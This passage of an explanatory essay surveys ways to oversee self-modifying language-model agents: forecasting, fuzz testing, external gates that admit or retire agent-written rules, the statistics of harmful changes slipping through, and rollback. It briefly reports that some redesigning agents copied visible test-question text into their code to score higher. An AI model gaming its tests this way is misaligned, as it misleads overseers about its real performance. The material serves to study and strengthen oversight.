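An organisation that assumed its rules were binding at *c* = 0.6 when *c* was really 0.9 would expect a loss of 175 but incur a loss of 4,767. High transparency is harmful throughout because the agents learn to follow a wrong rule.

The best result is partly luck, because the agents' error and the outdated rule's error cancel out. With low transparency, the two agents' preferences diverge until they prefer the first good about 80 and 26 per cent of the time, an average of 53. At *c* = 0.6, the outdated rule lowers this to 0.4 × 53, or about 21 per cent, which is almost ideal. If the organisation then corrected its rule to 20 per cent, the same setting would give about 33 per cent, and stricter rules would work better. A setting that suits the old organisation can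 therefore be wrong for the new one, and the twin has to predict the new one.

Köhler-Bußmeier and Rölke currently choose the settings by what they call an "educated guess", and they plan to adjust them to match observations of the real system. Until someone does this, a forecast is more useful for rejecting changes that look bad under every plausible setting than for approving a change that looks good under one.

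### Testing a structure that appears only at run time

The next check is to run the changed system. Testers of ordinary software write down inputs and the results they expect. This is difficult when agents form their groups and links while running, because nobody can list the possible situations in advance. A program that could always distinguish right results from wrong ones would need a good model of the system. Kantert, Tomforde and colleagues point out in *Coverage-guided Intelligent Test Loop* that engineers with such a model would hardly need self-organisation.

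Kantert and colleagues propose adapting coverage-guided testing in two stages. This technique directs test inputs towards parts of a program that earlier tests have not reached, and engineers have used it to find crashes and security holes in complex software.

Testing starts with a single agent. A program called a fuzzer generates a configuration and a series of messages for the agent. A second program runs the agent on this input and records which branches of the agent's code are reached. If the input reaches new code or causes a failure, a test manager stores the input and has the fuzzer explore further. This can reveal crashes and messages that break the agreed format.

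The second stage tests the whole group. The fuzzer uses the stored inputs to switch different parts of the agents on and off, which produces different patterns of cooperation. A scoring function rates how well the group copes, and the designer examines the worst cases.

Tests that completely cover each agent reveal little about how the group will behave. In the example of ten agents and two servers, a test of one agent could run both branches of its rule (move and stay) without revealing that all the agents will move together. A test of the group would reveal this, but only if the scoring function penalises repeated moves. The fuzzer also cannot try every combination of the agents' ways of working, since ten agents with 20 ways each have about ten trillion combinations.

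The method needs runs that testers can repeat exactly, which is often impossible with language-model agents. It also ignores internal settings that an agent's controller never selects, on the assumption that the agent cannot reach them in operation. That assumption would not hold for an agent that can rewrite its controller.

A self-organising test system could help testers keep up with a self-organising group, but Kantert and colleagues ask who would then test the test system. A second such system added to check the first would need testing too. They suggest that established coverage measures would at least make the tests more standardised. Their paper presents a concept without experiments, so it is unclear how many harmful redesigns the method would catch.

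### A gate outside the agent

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built and tested a system that covers trial, admission, monitoring and withdrawal. A language-model agent writes lasting rules for itself, and a separate program decides which ones to keep. The agent's model does not change, and the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored test cases. The system repeats four steps:

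- **Detect.** An evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after every turn. It raises an alarm if progress stalls at a low level or falls well below its earlier best. A low score alone is not enough, because long tasks start with low scores.
- **Notice.** The system puts the finding and its evidence in a workspace outside the conversation.
- **Heal.** The agent reads the notice and writes a rule, such as to check a file's location before any destructive action.
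- **Validate.** The outside program tests the rule and keeps or retires it.

To validate a rule, the program replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases, which are earlier sessions in which the agent did well on some measure. The rule must improve the target measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failures, and no measure may fall by 0.05 or more in any replayed session. A separate guard retests all stored cases with all current rules active.

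If replay is impossible, the program tries the rule in the next three sessions and keeps it if the original failure stops or becomes rarer. This test is much weaker because it includes no protected cases.

The researchers compared the agent with an otherwise identical one without self-healing. They tested four models on four sets of tasks, with four attempts at each task. AppWorld involves everyday apps, Terminal-Bench involves typed commands, and the other two sets involve customer service for an airline and a shop. The last column shows the four models' average gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

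| Tasks | Number of tasks | Rules proposed | Rules kept | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 168 | 594 | 230 | 0.016 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 | 70 | 70 | 0.066 |
| Airline | 50 | 422 | 211 | 0.019 |
| Shop | 114 | 1,220 | 733 | 0.022 |

The self-healing agent scored higher in all 16 comparisons. Most gains were small, such as GPT-5.6 Terra's rise from 0.701 to 0.723 on AppWorld, and only two were clearly larger than chance would explain. Gains in all 16 comparisons are still good evidence of some benefit, although the comparisons are not independent because they share tasks and models.

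The benefit may have come from the rules rather than from the gate. The largest average gain was on Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible and the program kept every rule, although with only ten tasks this could be chance. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an agent that keeps its new rules immediately, with only the later guard to check them. Without that comparison, the effect of the gate cannot be separated from the effect of the rules.

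### What the gate caught and missed

The rules the gate rejected are the clearest evidence for using it. Replay led to 420 admissions and 383 rejections. In 211 of the rejections, the rule had improved its target but made a protected result worse, so a gate that checked only the target would have admitted it. These 211 were a third of the rules that improved their target.

Some of these failures may have been noise, because the agent behaves slightly differently each time and the program makes up to 20 comparisons (four measures in each of up to five sessions). If each comparison had a 3 per cent chance of a random fall of 0.05, a program making all 20 would reject a harmless rule 46 per cent of the time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

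Evaluators also make mistakes. During development, the language models that judged the agent's work penalised it for using the self-healing tools. This error affected 14 per cent of the sampled explanations and produced 31 false scores of zero. Clearer instructions reduced the affected share to 0.17 per cent and the false zeros to one.

With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the self-healing agent led the unmodified one by 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks but trailed it by 0.016 in the last quarter, by which time the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate, so the harm must have come from the rules' combined effect. The rules may have conflicted, or the agent may have had too much text to handle.

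The guard missed this decline. It retests only stored cases and reacts only if the score on one of them falls by at least 0.05, but the loss was small and spread over many tasks. The researchers noticed the decline because an unmodified agent was doing the same work. An operator usually wouldn't have this comparison, but could get it by running an unmodified copy on a sample of real tasks.

Such checks raised the total cost of the runs from about $177 to $304. Tasks also took between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for the evaluator.

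### How a harmful change passes

A gate with only two protected cases is easy to pass. Suppose a change fixes its target failure but breaks 10 per cent of the tasks that used to work. If the gate picks its protected cases at random, each has a 90 per cent chance of being unaffected, so the change passes all *m* cases with probability 0.9<sup>*m*</sup>.

| Protected cases | Chance of passing if the change breaks 10% of tasks | Chance of passing if it breaks 2% |
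|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 13% |

To catch the change 95 per cent of the time, the gate needs 29 protected cases if the change breaks 10 per cent of tasks, and 149 if it breaks 2 per cent. Choosing cases similar to the tasks the change is meant to improve would help catch side effects on related tasks, but would miss side effects elsewhere.

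More cases also make it harder for good changes to pass. If the agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing each protected case at random, a gate with 20 cases rejects a harmless change 64 per cent of the time. Running each case three times and taking the majority result cuts this to about 14 per cent but triples the number of runs.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead weighs gains against losses. Its gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts those that only one version solves. Suppose the new version fixes five tasks and breaks three. An ordinary gate accepts it because the average has risen, but even if the change made no real difference, five or more of the eight would be improvements 36 per cent of the time. Eight improvements and no losses would happen by chance less than 0.4 per cent of the time, so the gate can accept that result. It can also count losses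 more heavily than gains.

This gate was compared with one that accepts any higher average, using four models and five benchmarks. In 19 of 20 settings, accepted changes broke a smaller share of working tasks under this gate, and in the other setting the share was equal. On a mathematics benchmark with DeepSeek-V4, the share was zero, compared with 36.5 per cent under the other gate, and the final score was 48.78, compared with 34.15. The higher scores show that the gate still accepted useful changes rather than avoiding losses by rejecting everything.

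Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove how large a change's side effects can be before it stops being worth keeping. If an agent fails a fifth of its work and a change raises success there by 30 percentage points, the overall gain is 6 points. The change is then worth keeping as long as results on the other four fifths shift by less than 7.5 points on average. They also show that a gate needs fresh reference data after each accepted change. As the agent improves, the remaining gains become smaller and take more testing to confirm, so progress may stop because of the testing required, even if good ideas remain.

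### Repeated selection on the same tests

The more changes agents propose, the more likely it is that a harmful one gets through the gate. A change that breaks 10 per cent of tasks has a 12 per cent chance of passing all 20 protected cases. If agents propose ten such changes and the gate draws new cases for each, the chance that at least one passes is 73 per cent.

Selecting the version with the highest score causes a similar error. Suppose 20 changes have no effect, and each new version solves half of 100 test tasks on average. Chance will make the top scorer look about 9 percentage points better than it is. *RRSI* (2026) reports that earlier redesign methods kept little of their measured gain when run on new tasks, and that several of the resulting harnesses did worse than the one they started from.

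Detailed feedback can make a redesign overfit more to the tasks used to select it. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), redesigned harnesses scored 2.0 points higher on those tasks than on new ones when the redesigning agent got little feedback, and 3.2 points higher when it got the richest feedback. Harnesses written by hand had no such gap. Some agents that could see the text of test questions copied parts of it into their code.

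One safeguard is to hide the test cases from the redesigning agent and use new ones for the final decision. In *VERSE* (2026), the agent learns which test tasks its last edit fixed or broke, but never sees their content. The final test uses 108 tasks released a month after the newest ones used in the redesign. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) limits the risk of ever keeping a useless change over a whole series of changes. If people accept a 5 per cent risk, the gate might allow 2.5 per cent for the first decision, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on. Later changes then need stronger evidence, so the gate misses more real improvements.

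Xiaobo Wang and colleagues found that a strict gate discards many good versions. A looser rule can keep promising ones available for further development. *DarwinX* (2026) lets a version with a limited risk of regressions serve as the starting point for others, but requires stricter, repeated confirmation before promoting it.

### Tests that share the change's mistakes

New test cases do not help if they have the same flaw as the old ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes large gains on new tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The gains came partly from knowledge of the benchmark that a stronger model had written into the harness. This knowledge was useful on the new tasks only because those tasks came from the same benchmark. Tests on a different kind of work would be more informative, which is why *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* uses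 five benchmarks that played no part in the redesign.

The test and the change may also use the same wrong model. If Sonar's twin overestimates how closely agents follow rules, it will recommend stricter rules and then predict that they will work.

A second evaluator can help only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 per cent of harmful changes. Both will miss only 4 per cent if their errors are unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they always overlook the same changes. Two copies of one language model are probably closer to the second case. Direct evidence of the outcome, such as whether a payment arrived, is better than another opinion, and Tayebati and colleagues' gate uses it when available.

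*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tests the gate itself, using a simulated group of agents that handles loan applications. It checks admitted changes against data the gate has not used and counts the wrong admissions. The simulation does not test whether a language model can invent the changes, so a gate that does well there could still fail against more varied proposals.

### Withdrawing a change

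A change is easiest to undo when it is separate from other changes and leaves a record. Tayebati and colleagues store every rule as text, with the evidence for keeping it, so a program can delete one rule and leave the rest. *PACE* (2026) tests an edit before installing it and can restore the earlier version if a later, fuller evaluation shows that the edit made performance worse.

Changes that build on one another are harder to remove. Capra and colleagues note that Sonar may have to undo many older changes before it can apply new ones. If an organisation added an agent, gave it a role and sent it all the work of a certain kind, it would have to move the work and reassign the role before deleting the agent. Other agents may also have adapted in the meantime, so restoring one agent's old rules may not restore the old system.

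Removing a bad rule does not restore a deleted file or take back a private message that has been sent, and Tayebati and colleagues say their guarantees do not cover irreversible actions. A rule can do such harm even before it is admitted, because it has to be in force while the program tests it. Operators can reduce this risk by testing on a copy of the system, or by holding back payments, deletions and messages until the trial ends. Neither works well for tasks whose outcome depends on a real person's reply.

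The trial should also test withdrawing the redesign. In the Amazon outage, even a correct plan did not help until engineers repaired the address records by hand.
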